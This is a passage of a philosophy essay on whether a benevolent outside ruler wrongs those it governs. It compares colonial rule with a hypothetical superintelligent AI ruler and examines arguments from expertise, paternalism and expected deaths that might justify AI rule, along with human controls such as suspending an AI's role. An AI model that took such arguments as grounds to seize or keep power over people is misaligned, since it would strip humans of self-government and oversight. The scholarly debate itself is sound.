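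The benevolent outside ruler doesn't favour its own interests, and it could publish enough of its reasoning for anyone to check, so it might prove its impartiality better than any parliament could. People would still disagree about what equality requires, such as who should get a donated organ first, and someone who thought the ruler had the wrong principle wouldn't see its decision as equal treatment. Losing voters can at least see that their votes counted equally. But the ruler could offer something similar by holding a lottery between the rival answers, in which everyone's opinion would count equally.

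That would meet much of Christiano's demand. The public insult would also be weaker than in an oligarchy, because if nobody has a vote, everyone's judgment counts as much as their neighbour's, though less than the ruler's.

### Kolodny's claim against inferiority

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny argues by elimination that rank matters. According to Wilson (2024), in a review also titled *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny holds that people have claims on others to improve their lives, such as by keeping them safe, and claims that others not invade their bodies or perhaps their property. Kolodny imagines an ideal state that satisfies every claim to improvement and uses force only when justified. People could still reasonably ask what entitles this state to rule them. Neither kind of claim explains why that question is reasonable, so he proposes a further claim, against being another person's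 inferior.

Kolodny's ideal state governs about as well as the benevolent outside ruler, so he and the defenders of self-determination start from nearly the same puzzle.

For Kolodny, being inferior means having less power, authority or regard than someone else, where regard includes respect, courtesy and other people's willingness to serve one's interests. Many such inequalities are harmless because something tempers them. A driving examiner has power over a candidate, but only for forty minutes and only about driving, and the two might be equals elsewhere, such as on a parish council. A state's power, by contrast, is permanent, wide and almost impossible to escape.

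That power also belongs to particular people. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, quotes Kolodny's remark that the state "is, when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". Citizens would therefore rank below officials if nothing tempered the officials' power. Democracy tempers it by giving everyone the same opportunity to influence what officials do. The people as a whole must also be able to choose officials, overrule them and give them instructions they follow. Then no one has greater influence that makes them a citizen's superior.

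Kolodny is cautious about how much this proves. Pettit notes that Kolodny leaves open whether equal influence is necessary, since other conditions might be enough, such as officials living under their own laws and using their power only for impersonal reasons. *Democracy and Social Equality* goes further and argues that unequal power is at most contingently connected with social inequality. This has some force, since a foreigner who has lived in a town for thirty years without a vote may still be everyone's equal at work and in the pub.

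### The dispute over the fundamental wrong

Ypi, Christiano and Kolodny mostly find inferiority in how people are organised, whereas Agrawal and Buchanan (2025) find it in what colonizers thought of the people they ruled. In *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism*, they say the fundamental wrong was that colonizers regarded the colonized as unable to manage their own affairs, like children or mentally incompetent adults. They call this the nonautonomy assumption.

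In Agrawal and Buchanan's view, this assumption made it easier to commit the most serious of the other wrongs, which were exploiting and humiliating colonized people. It also encouraged colonizers to take away collective self-determination. The two accept that this was a serious wrong, but they think that denying people's autonomy is more basic than denying them political self-management. They criticise Stilz, Renzo and Ypi for concentrating on political structure and neglecting economic injustice and humiliation, both of which continued after independence.

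Weltman (2026), in *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, replies that they have changed the question. Stilz, Renzo and Ypi wanted to know what would be wrong even with a benign colony. The dispute involves three ideas that are easy to confuse:

- A fundamental wrong is one from which the other serious wrongs derive, or one that violates a more basic moral principle than they do.
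- A unique wrong is one that nothing but colonialism involves.
- A per se wrong is one that every case of colonialism involves, including a case without killing, theft or bad government.

Kidnapping illustrates the difference. Every kidnapper, even one who treats the victim well, deprives someone of their freedom, so depriving someone of their freedom is a per se wrong of kidnapping. It isn't unique to kidnapping, because a corrupt jailer does it too. The fundamental wrong might be that kidnappers see people as objects to trade for money, which would explain the threats and beatings. But an estranged father who kidnaps his son out of love doesn't see the boy that way, so a fundamental wrong of this kind need not be present in every case.

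Weltman seems right that Stilz, Renzo and Ypi were asking what makes colonialism wrong in itself. He also denies that Agrawal and Buchanan have found the fundamental wrong, because some terrible cases of colonialism began without the nonautonomy assumption. He gives three examples, some more convincing than others.

King James I's charter for English colonists in Virginia claimed for the Crown a share of the metals they mined. It also let them issue coins for trading with the native inhabitants, and so treated the inhabitants as capable of doing business. But the charter also called the inhabitants "Infidels and Savages," and people can trade with others they consider unfit to govern themselves.

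France invaded Algeria on the pretext that its ruler, the dey of Algiers, had hit the French consul in the face. Weltman argues that the blow would have been less insulting if the French had thought of Algerians as children. Their reaction may show how they saw the dey, but they could still have had a low opinion of his subjects.

Korea is a better example. Japan colonised it largely to control the area around Japan and gain a bigger international role. The colonial government even clashed with Japanese settlers because it treated Koreans as potential citizens, while the settlers thought them uncivilised. "Potential" citizens may not be ready yet, so the government perhaps still assumed, to some degree, that Koreans couldn't run their own lives. But a government can conquer its neighbour for strategic reasons without having any view on that question, and Weltman needs only one convincing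 case.

The benevolent outside ruler need not make the nonautonomy assumption either. It could think that people are fully able to govern themselves and still rule them because it governs better. (Whether humans would be incapable beside a superintelligence is a separate question.) Agrawal and Buchanan could answer that overruling competent adults for their own good treats them as children, whatever the ruler believes about them. That answer is reasonable, but the wrong would then be the overruling itself and would no longer depend on an attitude that some colonizers may have lacked.

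### Whether people can rank below a machine

If the complaint is about rank, there must be someone whom people rank below. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) writes that "only natural individuals can stand in relations of inferiority and superiority to each other". According to Pettit, Kolodny calls it "a kind of category mistake" to rank a person below a collective body such as the state. The state can have a will, and people can be subject to it, but any complaint about inferiority must be about the natural persons who make the state's decisions.

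On this account, nobody can be the social inferior of a program that sets taxes, just as nobody is the social inferior of a river that floods their house. Kolodny traces people's dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of other social animals. This fits the account, because a machine has no place in a pecking order.

The case of a machine that resembles a person is less clear. Suppose the ruler is conscious, takes pride in its position and expects people to thank it. It isn't a natural person, but it seems as able as a human king to look down on people. If so, Kolodny's restriction looks too narrow, and the self-determination complaint would be at least partly about fairness between persons, one of whom makes all the decisions.

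Even then, the complaint would depend on details that have little to do with who makes the laws. As Pettit explains Kolodny's account, greater power becomes subordination when the stronger party uses it or welcomes having it, or when the weaker party submits to it. Submission includes feeling grateful that the stronger party is gentle. So if people were content and felt indebted to their ruler, their gratitude might be part of what made them inferior. On Stilz's theory, their contentment could instead remove their complaint.

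Pettit objects that this makes inferiority too easy to end. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, Torvald has legal power over his wife Nora. Pettit argues that if Nora's problem is subordination, Torvald could solve it by being entirely well disposed towards her and perhaps regretting his power. Similarly, a modest ruler might avoid ranking above people without giving up any of its powers. The objection may be slightly unfair to Kolodny, because the ruler would still exercise its power every day. But the ruler acts only for impersonal reasons, so it meets some of the conditions that Kolodny thinks can temper an official's power. It most clearly fails the condition of accountability.

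The complaint could instead apply to the people who built the machine, as an ordinary fairness complaint about a company with too much power. If they can retrain the machine or give it orders, its decisions are largely theirs, and everyone else ranks below them just as citizens rank below unelected officials.

In the test case, the builders keep no control and live under the same laws as everyone else. But they decided for everyone that this ruler would govern. That was an enormous inequality of power, and the fact that it was brief hardly makes it less serious, because nobody can escape the result. People alive at the time can fairly complain that the builders treated their own judgment as good enough to settle everyone's future.

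People would still have a complaint against the ruler after its builders died. A girl born a century after it was built could not remove it and would have no more say than her great-grandparents had, even though the arrangement no longer placed any human above her. So the complaint cannot be only about ranking below the builders. She would have just as little say if nobody had chosen the arrangement, for example if a weather-forecasting program had taken over the world through an accident its designers could not have foreseen.

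### When everyone is equally subject

Kolodny comes close to discussing this situation in a reply to Sofia Alexandratos, who thinks he neglects the wider social frameworks in which people meet. He answers that such frameworks can produce inferiority either when some people have more influence over them than others, or when nobody has any influence over them but they still favour some people. Under the benevolent outside ruler, no human has more influence than another, and the ruler's laws favour nobody. By this reasoning, the ruler's subjects have no complaint about being inferior to one another.

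Other philosophers say that people can be dominated without an identifiable superior, as might seem to happen under rule by a machine. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, defends one such theory, by Dorothea Gädeke. Gädeke describes a taxi driver who passes a person of colour and picks up a white person further back in the queue. The driver doesn't interfere with anyone's choice, but he acts out a hierarchy he did not create.

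The theory still needs one group to do better than another. Kolodny points out that Gädeke doesn't think sexist norms dominate the men who walk in a park, because the norms give those men power, even though the men can't control the norms either. Norms that left everyone equally powerless would apparently dominate nobody in this structural sense.

In *Migration and the Point of Self-Determination*, Gadomski applies the idea of rank to whole groups. He argues from twentieth-century anti-colonial struggles that self-determination is meant to prevent hierarchy between groups, particularly domination. One of his reasons is that it is hard to explain how millions of people could act on a single will, and he finds the record of actual democracies unimpressive. On his account, a rich state usually can't appeal to self-determination to keep migrants out, because they don't threaten to oppress it.

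This may be a good account of what colonized peoples needed from international law. But humanity as a whole has no other group of people above it. Gadomski could count the AI as a group, or he could rely on the part of his account about domination. The second option would bring back the republican complaint about having a master, since Pettit thinks that artificial wills can dominate people even though they can't outrank them.

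Wilson suggests that people could lose some of their standing even if they were all equally powerless. Kolodny thinks equal relationships matter chiefly as a defence against hierarchy. Wilson thinks people may also have a positive claim to them, and that sharing power may be an important part of being equals. Citizens who need one another's votes have to listen to people they would otherwise ignore. The ruler's subjects wouldn't need to persuade one another of anything, and might come to relate to one another more like passengers on the same train.

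That would be a real loss in how people relate to one another. But the passengers are already equals. They lack the experience of governing together, which is very close to what Lovett and Zuehl mean by joint authorship.

### How much of the complaint is left

Counting standing as part of fairness explains much of the anger at colonial rule. The Spectator told Indians that representative government suited Europeans and not Asians, and anyone would resent that, even from a government that built excellent railways. Counting standing also explains the complaint against the builders, and at least part of the complaint against an AI that is enough like a person to be someone's superior.

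Suppose the ruler were replaced by Lovett and Zuehl's algorithm, which produces perfectly just laws from facts about society. Suppose also that the algorithm has no consciousness, everyone who built it is dead, and all humans are equally subject to its laws. Anyone who still objects must be objecting that people don't decide their own laws, not that they are ranked as inferiors. Counting standing as a matter of fairness doesn't answer that objection.

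Giving everyone no votes is as equal as giving everyone one vote. Anyone who calls having no votes unfair must therefore add that people are due some say in how they live together, however little anyone else has. That is the self-determination complaint, and the ruler would find it no easier to answer if it were called a fairness complaint.

People may disagree about how serious the remaining complaint is. Kolodny doubts that belonging to a self-governing polity is valuable, so for him there may not be much left to object to once rank is gone. Pettit notes that Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable, though less obviously so than being someone's inferior. People who are horrified by colonial rule would probably be less horrified by the algorithm, because nobody would be looking down on them. But they would probably still object strongly to the computer that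 chose their spouses, and hardly at all to one that set interest rates, so the strength of the remaining complaint may depend on which decisions the ruler makes.

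## The view that good outside rule does no wrong of its own

Instrumentalists judge governments only by their results, so they don't object to any ruler who governs well. They think a foreign government would wrong nobody if it avoided the massacres, theft and neglect of real empires and governed better than any local one.

This view is attractive because hardly anyone has authorised the government they live under. Buchanan (2002), in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, argues that no existing state has the consent of most of its citizens, or any way of asking them all. A person born in Sweden never agreed to Swedish law. If that doesn't wrong the Swedes, those who reject the view have to explain why unauthorised rule becomes wrong when the ruler comes from outside.

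### Buchanan on protecting rights

Buchanan's own theory, which is much older than the paper with Agrawal on colonialism, starts from a duty. Everyone has to help ensure that all people have access to institutions that protect their basic rights, as long as the cost isn't excessive. Someone who could stop a murder by waving to a nearby policeman, and doesn't bother, can't claim to regard the victim as an equal. Nobody has a right not to be made to do what this duty requires, and fulfilling it takes a government that makes and enforces laws. A government therefore doesn't wrong people merely by ruling them, provided that it meets three conditions:

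- It does a credible job of protecting the basic rights of everyone it rules.
- It respects those rights itself while doing so.
- It did not take power by wrongly deposing a legitimate government.

The rulers need not belong to the people they rule, and Buchanan deliberately leaves open whether a military occupation could be legitimate.

He treats self-determination as a remedy. On his theory, which Michel Seymour discusses in *Secession as a Remedial Right* (2007), a group may break away without the state's agreement only to escape grave injustice, such as persistent violations of human rights, the unjust seizure of its territory, or the state's repeated breaking of an agreement to give it autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two sides can still agree to part even where there has been no injustice. Seymour accepts the general idea but thinks that refusing to let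 a nation run its internal affairs is itself one of the injustices. On his view, a ruler that kept the final say over everything might give people grounds to leave.

The benevolent outside ruler protects and respects basic rights, so under Buchanan's theory its legitimacy depends on whom it deposed. It may be legitimate if it replaced a tyrant, but it is a usurper if it replaced a decent democracy. Buchanan includes this condition because without it, a government that unjustly overthrew a good one would count as legitimate. But a strict instrumentalist can't easily say what was unjust about the overthrow if everyone's rights are just as safe afterwards.

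Buchanan is not a strict instrumentalist, because he also thinks a government needs democratic authorisation wherever that is possible. He reasons that equals can fairly ask why only some of them make the laws. His argument assumes that democracy can protect everyone's basic interests, so people lose no protection by insisting on an equal say. He finds it harder to show that they should have an equal say even when that would leave them less protected. If a democracy would protect basic interests well enough and the outside ruler would only add comforts, Buchanan should side with the democracy. If the democracy would leave some people unprotected, it is unclear what he should conclude.

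He also raises a problem for instrumentalists. A duty to protect rights gives people a reason to support some government, but it doesn't explain why they should support a particular one. When several governments could protect rights, he thinks democratic choice decides between them. A people with a decent government of its own could therefore tell an outside ruler that they were already doing their duty, and that they didn't have to switch just because the ruler would protect rights slightly better.

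### Arneson's mountaineers

Richard Arneson's *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (2004) opens with a line from a Bertolt Brecht play, that things belong to people who are good for them. Arneson thinks much the same about political power.

In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019), Arneson imagines five strangers in danger high on a mountain, roped together because the slope is so steep. Three are experienced mountaineers, and two know nothing about mountains. The beginners ask for an equal say in choosing the route, since the choice affects all five equally. The experts, who happen to be stronger, refuse and make them follow. Arneson sides with the experts. He thinks nobody has a right to take part in a decision when doing so makes the decision worse and causes others serious, avoidable harm.

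One might reply that the beginners do have a claim to a say, but the danger outweighs it. Arneson answers that the stakes in politics are also very high, so a weak claim would be outweighed there too. He then lowers the stakes on the mountain, so that a mistake means broken bones or another night in the cold, and still finds no such claim. He also imagines the descent lasting a lifetime, in case readers were tolerating the experts only as an emergency measure.

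Arneson would judge governments by all their effects and keep whichever did best. He doesn't conclude that experts have a right to rule. Giving everyone a vote might make people more public-spirited, so a democracy could give people better lives than experts would, even with worse laws. But if a benevolent outside ruler did best even with the effects of losing self-government counted, Arneson should want it to stay.

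Arneson thinks people who care most about equality or domination may have to accept undemocratic rule too. He imagines a Northern Ireland in which a stable Protestant majority uses free elections to subordinate Catholics. Everyone has a vote, but the society is still rigidly hierarchical. To illustrate domination, he describes a troll who lives under a bridge and could stop people from crossing, but is completely settled on never doing so. Republicans would say the troll dominates them. Arneson replies that this is mild compared with real bullying by one's neighbours, and that if only an undemocratic government could stop the bullying, republicans should prefer it. Republicans could agree and still say that the government dominates people, though it is a lesser evil than the neighbours.

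The mountain example works partly because the beginners would endanger people who object to the risk. Suppose instead that all five climbers are competent. A famous guide climbs up, seizes the rope, and gets them down an hour sooner with fewer bruises, though all five would rather have found their own way. The guide seems to have wronged them. The guide restricts their liberty for their own good, and Arneson says his argument doesn't depend on doing that, because the experts restrict the beginners for the sake of the others.

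Actual peoples are never unanimous, which supports Arneson's argument. Children can't choose, and some adults would gladly give up their vote for a longer life. When a majority insists on governing itself, these people suffer some of the resulting harm, and an outside ruler could claim to act for them.

It is also hard to know what the best results are when people disagree about justice. Laura Valentini argues that when the disagreement is deep and reasonable, justice itself requires democracy. The ruler's lottery between rival answers might meet part of that requirement, but Arneson would need to explain why the losers should accept his standard for judging governments.

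### Valentini's question about consent

In *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism*, Valentini accepts that colonialism was abhorrent, but denies that it involved the further wrong Ypi describes. She imagines Sweden peacefully taking over Canada. Canadians keep their civil liberties and social services, and take part in the new union's decisions on equal terms. If they still have a complaint, it must be that someone did not consent, and Valentini asks whose consent was missing.

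If outside rule over Canada required the consent of each Canadian, the same requirement would condemn far too much. It would forbid a policeman to stop an attacker who never agreed to any laws. It would also make the present government of Spain guilty of the same procedural wrong as the Spanish conquest of the Americas, since most Spaniards have never consented to that government. If Canada had to consent as a collective, then a tyranny would also have to consent before an outsider could take it over, even if its subjects longed for that.

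Valentini thinks one could avoid this by protecting only collectives that treat their members reasonably justly. Taking over Canada might then be wrong because it would frustrate people's interest in making their own institutions. Or it might disrespect them by ignoring rules they accept, as a tourist in Britain does by jumping a queue. But she thinks many colonised societies, like their colonisers, probably weren't reasonably just. So either a peaceful and just takeover is never wrong in itself, or it is a wrong that real colonisers rarely if ever committed.

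Valentini seems to conclude too quickly that the people of an unjust state have no claim against annexation. Switzerland did not let women vote in national elections until 1971. Suppose Sweden had peacefully annexed it in 1970 and given everyone the vote. If excluding women made Switzerland unjust, then on Valentini's account the annexation would have wronged nobody, not even the women who had campaigned for decades to vote as Swiss citizens. The Swiss state couldn't speak for these women, but that didn't entitle Sweden to speak for them. They might have welcomed the result, but Sweden should surely have asked them.

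### Weltman's defence of cosmopolitans

Cosmopolitans think moral concern doesn't stop at borders. Their critics say this would justify civilising missions, because if a state may protect people's rights by force at home, it could presumably do the same abroad. Weltman (2024), in *Saving cosmopolitanism from colonialism*, advises cosmopolitans to accept that such missions could be justified in principle, but to point out that no actual empire has come close to meeting the conditions. He therefore holds that colonialism is not wrong in itself. Weltman (2020), in *Colonialism, Injustices of the Past, and the Hole in Nine*, traces the position to Charles Beitz, who wrote in 1979 that colonies have a right to independence insofar as it would reduce injustice.

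Weltman imagines a famine that drives a group of Afghans to claim part of Colorado so they can grow food. They set up a peaceful democracy there and respect everyone's rights. He also imagines Canada annexing the United States without bloodshed and bringing universal health care and better gun laws. He doesn't think a cosmopolitan could object to either in principle.

Weltman also argues that a right to self-determination strong enough to rule out all colonialism would be too strong, because it would also let a people close its borders, refuse to share its wealth with poorer countries, or secede to avoid paying taxes. The First Nations of Canada tend to oppose independence for Quebec because they fear they would fare worse there, and Weltman thinks a strong right to secede does not adequately address their concern. He adds that even Stilz accepts temporary foreign rule in some cases, and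 so has also given up the claim that colonialism is always wrong in itself.

But necessity can outweigh a claim without cancelling it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the example of a hiker who breaks into a stranger's cabin to survive a blizzard and burns the furniture for warmth. The hiker acts permissibly but still owes the owner for the furniture. Similarly, the Afghans may be justified in taking the land and still owe the Coloradans something, such as a say in what happens when the famine ends. Stilz can likewise hold that an emergency overrides a people's claim to govern itself, and that the foreign power has to leave afterwards because the claim survives. Such a claim doesn't have to be strong enough to justify closing borders or excusing the rich from taxes.

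The remaining case, the Canadian annexation, involves no emergency. Weltman is consistent in accepting it, but most people would probably see it as a reason to doubt his view.

### Why good outside rule might only seem wrong

Moore (2016), in *Justice and Colonialism*, objects that instrumentalists can't explain the deep intuition that colonial rule wrongs its subjects however the rulers behave. People often treat this intuition as a fixed point, like the wrongness of slavery, and build their moral theories around it. Moore also imagines a colony that is exploited by foreign rulers and then, after independence, by local elites in the same way. She asks whether independence has changed nothing.

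Instrumentalists reply that people distrust the stipulation of a benevolent foreign ruler because nobody has ever met one. Valentini suggests that it is sensible to condemn all takeovers, since real ones are usually violent and predatory. People who learned from real cases then still object, out of habit, when a philosopher describes a harmless one.

This plausibly explains how people react to empires, but many people have also been overruled in private life by someone who meant well. A thirty-year-old woman's father may love her, know her well and have excellent judgment about flats. If he cancelled her lease and signed a better one for her, she would still object, and probably not because she suspected him of anything. An instrumentalist could answer that fathers who do this usually choose badly, so it is useful for daughters to object every time. That may be true, but an instrumentalist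 could say something similar about almost any example, which makes the explanation hard to test.

The history is also inconclusive. Weltman points out that when the Indian National Congress called for complete independence in 1930, it based its case largely on the harm British rule had done, including economic damage and bad education. But in the sentence he quotes, the Congress accuses Britain first of depriving Indians of their freedom and then of exploiting them, so it seems to have counted both as wrongs.

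Even if instrumentalists are right, they should still want people to remain suspicious of rulers who call themselves benevolent. Most such rulers are lying or mistaken, so it may be best for people to resist all of them, even if they occasionally resist a good one.

### What studies of outside rule have found

Instrumentalists need to know how outside rule has worked in practice. In *Colonialism and Modern Income* (2009), the economists James Feyrer and Bruce Sacerdote compared about 80 islands in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans. Europeans may have stayed longest in the most promising places, which would make long colonisation look beneficial even if it wasn't. To address this, Feyrer and Sacerdote used wind patterns, which affected how early sailing ships reached an island but shouldn't otherwise affect its income today. Each extra century as a colony went with roughly 40% higher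 income per person and with lower infant mortality.

The study compares longer colonisation with shorter, so it can't show how the islands would have done if Europeans had left them alone. It also measures the incomes of current residents. On many Caribbean islands, violence, forced labour and disease killed most of the original inhabitants, and slave ships brought the ancestors of most of today's residents. High incomes on these islands today don't show that colonial rule was good for the people who first lived under it.

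*Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (Lakshmi Iyer, 2010) compares districts that the British governed themselves with districts that they left to Indian princes. The directly ruled districts had more productive farms, but the British may have annexed the best land. To account for this, Iyer uses a policy of Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, who annexed princely states whose rulers died without a natural heir. Whether a ruler died without an heir was largely a matter of luck. In this comparison, the directly ruled districts had no farming advantage, and they had fewer schools, health centres and roads after independence.

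This counts against British administration, though the estimate depends on the few states that Dalhousie annexed in this way. It doesn't compare British rule with self-government, because the princes were unelected and kept their thrones only with British permission. Iyer suggests that they may have governed better partly because the British could depose them for misrule. If so, the threat of removal helped, even though it came from an empire.

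Neither study could vary who chose the rules while holding the rules fixed. *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), by Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman, reports an experiment that did this with 276 students at Brown University. The students played a game in which each player gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. After ten rounds, groups of four voted on whether to fine anyone who cheated a cooperative partner. A computer then randomly chose whether to count the votes, and if it ignored them, it randomly chose whether to introduce the fine.

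Some groups therefore had a fine they had voted for, and others had the same fine imposed by the computer. In the next round, about 72% of players cooperated under the chosen fine, compared with about 50% under the imposed one. Groups that vote for fines may contain more cooperative people, but a gap remained among players who had voted the same way.

This is good evidence that people can behave differently under a rule they have chosen. One reason may be that players learned from a successful vote that at least half their group wanted the fine, which made it safer to cooperate. Some players may also have resented being asked for a vote that the computer then ignored, whereas a benevolent outside ruler might never hold a vote. The experiment can't show whether the computer wronged anyone. An instrumentalist would count the extra cooperation as another benefit of voting, and a clever enough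 ruler might get the same cooperation with a larger fine.

### How much preventable death self-government is worth

Most defenders of self-determination don't claim that it outweighs everything. Stilz grants that a people's claim is weaker when it rests on alienation alone than when it also rests on injustice. This leaves open how much a people may give up to govern itself.

Suppose that a decent democracy has ten million citizens, of whom 80,000 die each year. An outside ruler could prevent 4,000 of these deaths with better hospitals and safer roads, but only by taking over the government. (In practice it could save many of these people by offering medicine and advice, so only the remaining deaths would be the price of self-government.)

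Arneson would let the ruler take over if the benefits exceeded any harm from losing self-government, and in principle he would say the same about 40 deaths. Weltman would probably agree, but would also consider the takeover's effects on the rest of the world. Buchanan would be more likely to call the ruler a usurper, because a state with mediocre hospitals can still protect basic rights credibly. He would answer differently if the 4,000 were dying in massacres that the government allowed. Stilz also has a threshold, minimal justice, and bad roads don't seem to put a government below it. Renzo would say that the takeover wronged people even if it was justified. Lovett and Zuehl explain what the citizens would lose, but their theory gives no way to weigh authorship against lives.

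A threshold can seem arbitrary, because dying on a bad road is no better than dying in a massacre. But Canadians live longer than Americans, and hardly anyone thinks this entitles Canada to annex the United States. Adults may refuse a treatment that would save their lives, and perhaps a people may likewise refuse outside rule that would save lives among them. The comparison is weakest for those who never agreed to the risk. If 1,000 of the 4,000 are children, the voters are accepting those deaths on the children's behalf, and it is much less clear that they have the right to do so.

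Now suppose the hospitals are fine, but the country faces a 1% chance of a disaster at the end of this century that would kill everyone in it. Only the ruler could prevent it, again by taking over. A 1% chance of ten million deaths amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, or 1,000 for each year of the century. Someone who counted only expected deaths among the present number of citizens would find this less serious than the bad hospitals. But the disaster would also prevent all later generations from existing and end the country's self-government.

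Even someone who cared only about self-government would have to take the disaster into account, because it would end self-government too. Permanent outside rule would be a terrible choice for that person, since it would give up all future self-government to avoid a 1% chance of losing it. Outside rule that ended after a century might be worth accepting. People would lose 100 years of self-government but avoid a 1% chance of losing all the years after that, which would be worthwhile if they could otherwise expect to govern themselves for more than 10,000 years. If the chance of disaster were 50%, the threshold would be 200 years.

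People who also want to stay alive should accept outside rule at lower risks than this, and an instrumentalist might accept it at almost any risk. But anyone who gives self-government much weight should care about how long the ruler stays as well as how many people it saves, because the ruler would need a new reason to remain once the danger had passed.

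## Whether the colonial argument applies to humanity under an AI

Colonial rulers were human, like the people they ruled, and they could eventually go home. An AI would not be human, but it might be a product of human culture rather than a foreigner, and it might actually be more capable than the people it ruled. It would also take over a world that has never governed itself as one body, and it might never leave. Any of these differences could change how well the colonial argument applies.

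### Foreign rule, home-grown rule or rule by its makers

Today's AI systems learned most of what they know from human writing. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) reports an argument by Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans that large models resemble markets, bureaucracies and the printing press more than they resemble intelligent agents, because they summarise and rearrange what human culture has produced. If this is right, these models are not a foreign power in the way a colonial ruler is.

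Future systems may be less familiar. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a description of advanced AI as an "alien mind" produced by a process quite unlike biological thought. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that AI is the first technology that could gradually replace people in every role they play in cultural evolution. If that happened, later systems might learn mostly from other systems' writing, and we could infer little about them from their distant human origins.

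Some of Mill's reasons why foreigners govern badly would not apply to an AI trained on human writing, since it would know local customs and might share some of people's sympathies. That weakens the argument that outsiders make bad rulers, but people still wouldn't make their own laws. A woman whose blog posts helped train the AI hasn't decided any of its laws, just as subjects don't write a king's laws by teaching him their language.

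The AI might also answer to its makers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that states seeking more international influence will be behind the most powerful AIs. If so, the comparison with empire becomes much stronger. If an AI governed Ghana on orders from Washington or Beijing, Ghana would be a colony. A company could be in charge instead, as the East India Company was in much of India.

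### Whether knowing best gives a right to rule

Agrawal and Buchanan describe colonizers who assumed that the people they ruled could not manage their own affairs. Those colonizers were wrong, but a superintelligence that thought the same of humans might be right, at least in the sense that it could manage their affairs better than they could. If so, humans could not give it the easiest reply to a colonial governor, which was that he was no better at governing than the people he ruled.

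The philosopher David Estlund gives another reply in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), where he argues against the economist Bryan Caplan's suggestion that people who understand economics should get more votes. Estlund calls it a fallacy to infer that someone who knows what the law should be has a right to make it: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If knowing best were enough, we could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by deciding whether they were correct, and if Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide.

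Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, points out that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, even though patients follow doctors' advice because doctors know more. Governments rarely have such consent, so he proposes that a justification for political power must instead be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Reasonable views include many mistaken ones, but not crazy or vicious ones.

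In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan answered that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us". This is a fair point against bare majority rule, but Estlund doesn't defend that. He notes that flipping a coin would give everyone the same zero chance of changing the result, and that nobody would accept laws made that way. He thinks democratic laws have authority because democracy tends to reach good decisions, and does so better than any other procedure that all reasonable people could accept. A jury's verdict binds people for similar reasons, even when it is wrong.

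Estlund's case against rule by experts depends on reasonable people being able to doubt the rulers' expertise. He also thinks a government can have authority over people who never consented to it, if it would have been wrong of them to refuse consent. If an AI's judgment were so plainly better that no reasonable person could doubt it, refusing consent might be wrong, and Estlund would find it harder to explain why the AI shouldn't rule.

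An AI could probably prove its expertise in medicine, where patients either recover or don't, but less easily on disputed moral questions. *Political Authority and Expertise* argues, against Estlund, that expertise can be a basis for political authority, but also that political questions are often too complex for anyone to have robust enough expertise. A superintelligence might have it, at least on most factual questions.

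### The comparison with children

Adults rule children without their consent, partly because adults know better. As *Child in the Moral Order* points out, even Mill, Isaiah Berlin and Robert Nozick, who strongly opposed coercing adults for their own good, accepted it for children. If human adults were like five-year-olds beside a superintelligence, perhaps it could justly rule them as parents rule a child.

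In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) sets two conditions for taking over someone's decisions on these grounds. The person must fall below a threshold of competence, and taking over must prevent enough serious mistakes. A large gap in ability isn't sufficient, so a brilliant accountant may not take over the household budget of a neighbour who manages tolerably well. A superintelligence would widen the gap without making anyone worse at governing.

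But the threshold may depend on what people have to decide. A ten-year-old can choose her own lunch but can't be trusted to drive. If new technology meant that one bad decision could kill everyone, humanity might fall below the threshold for that decision without becoming any stupider. This could justify an AI in controlling who may build dangerous viruses, but it wouldn't justify the AI in setting the school curriculum.

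Estlund also notes that voters have a weaker claim to be left alone than patients do, which supports the case for the ruler. Someone who refuses medicine mostly risks her own health, whereas a voter helps to rule other people. He doubts that a people is a single agent with its own right to self-rule. Even if it were, he says, its individual members would still be under the power of something other than themselves.

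Estlund considers a right against asymmetrical subjection. In a democracy, people have legal power over one another, but nobody has a legal power over others that they don't have over him. Colonial officials with extra power break this symmetry, and so would an AI that made the law for everyone. Estlund suspects that this right gives way when the gap in competence is of a certain kind, as it does for children, who have no vote. He concludes only that democrats need to explain why the threshold for voting should exclude small children but no ordinary adults, not that experts should rule. A superintelligence that took over government would in effect raise that threshold above every human.

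Parents' authority also ends, because children grow up and good parents help them to. A ruler that kept humanity in permanent childhood would be a bad parent. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) reverses the roles, treating AI as the growing child and recommending that people gradually loosen their control over it, as parents do with a teenager. Humans would then be the ageing parents, and grown-up children aren't entitled to run their parents' lives just because they are often smarter and better informed. They would be entitled to only if their parents could no longer cope.

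### Rost's six tests

Estlund's experts are people whose reasons others can at least follow. Rost argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, and that nobody has needed to say so because it has always been true. Rawls, for example, requires that citizens be able to assess the justification for political power, and Pettit requires that they be able to contest a ruler's decisions.

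Rost examines the assumption with six tests drawn from political theory and AI safety research. He tries each on a human institution, then applies all six to a superintelligence with a limited constitutional role, such as checking whether countries keep their treaties. Lower levels of government keep every power they haven't delegated, and human institutions can suspend or dissolve the AI's role and must periodically renew it. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job. This AI is much more constrained than the benevolent outside ruler, but Rost thinks it still fails four of the tests for reasons that better technology alone wouldn't remove.

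| Test | Human institution | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | COMPAS scores in US sentencing | Fails, and needs new theory |
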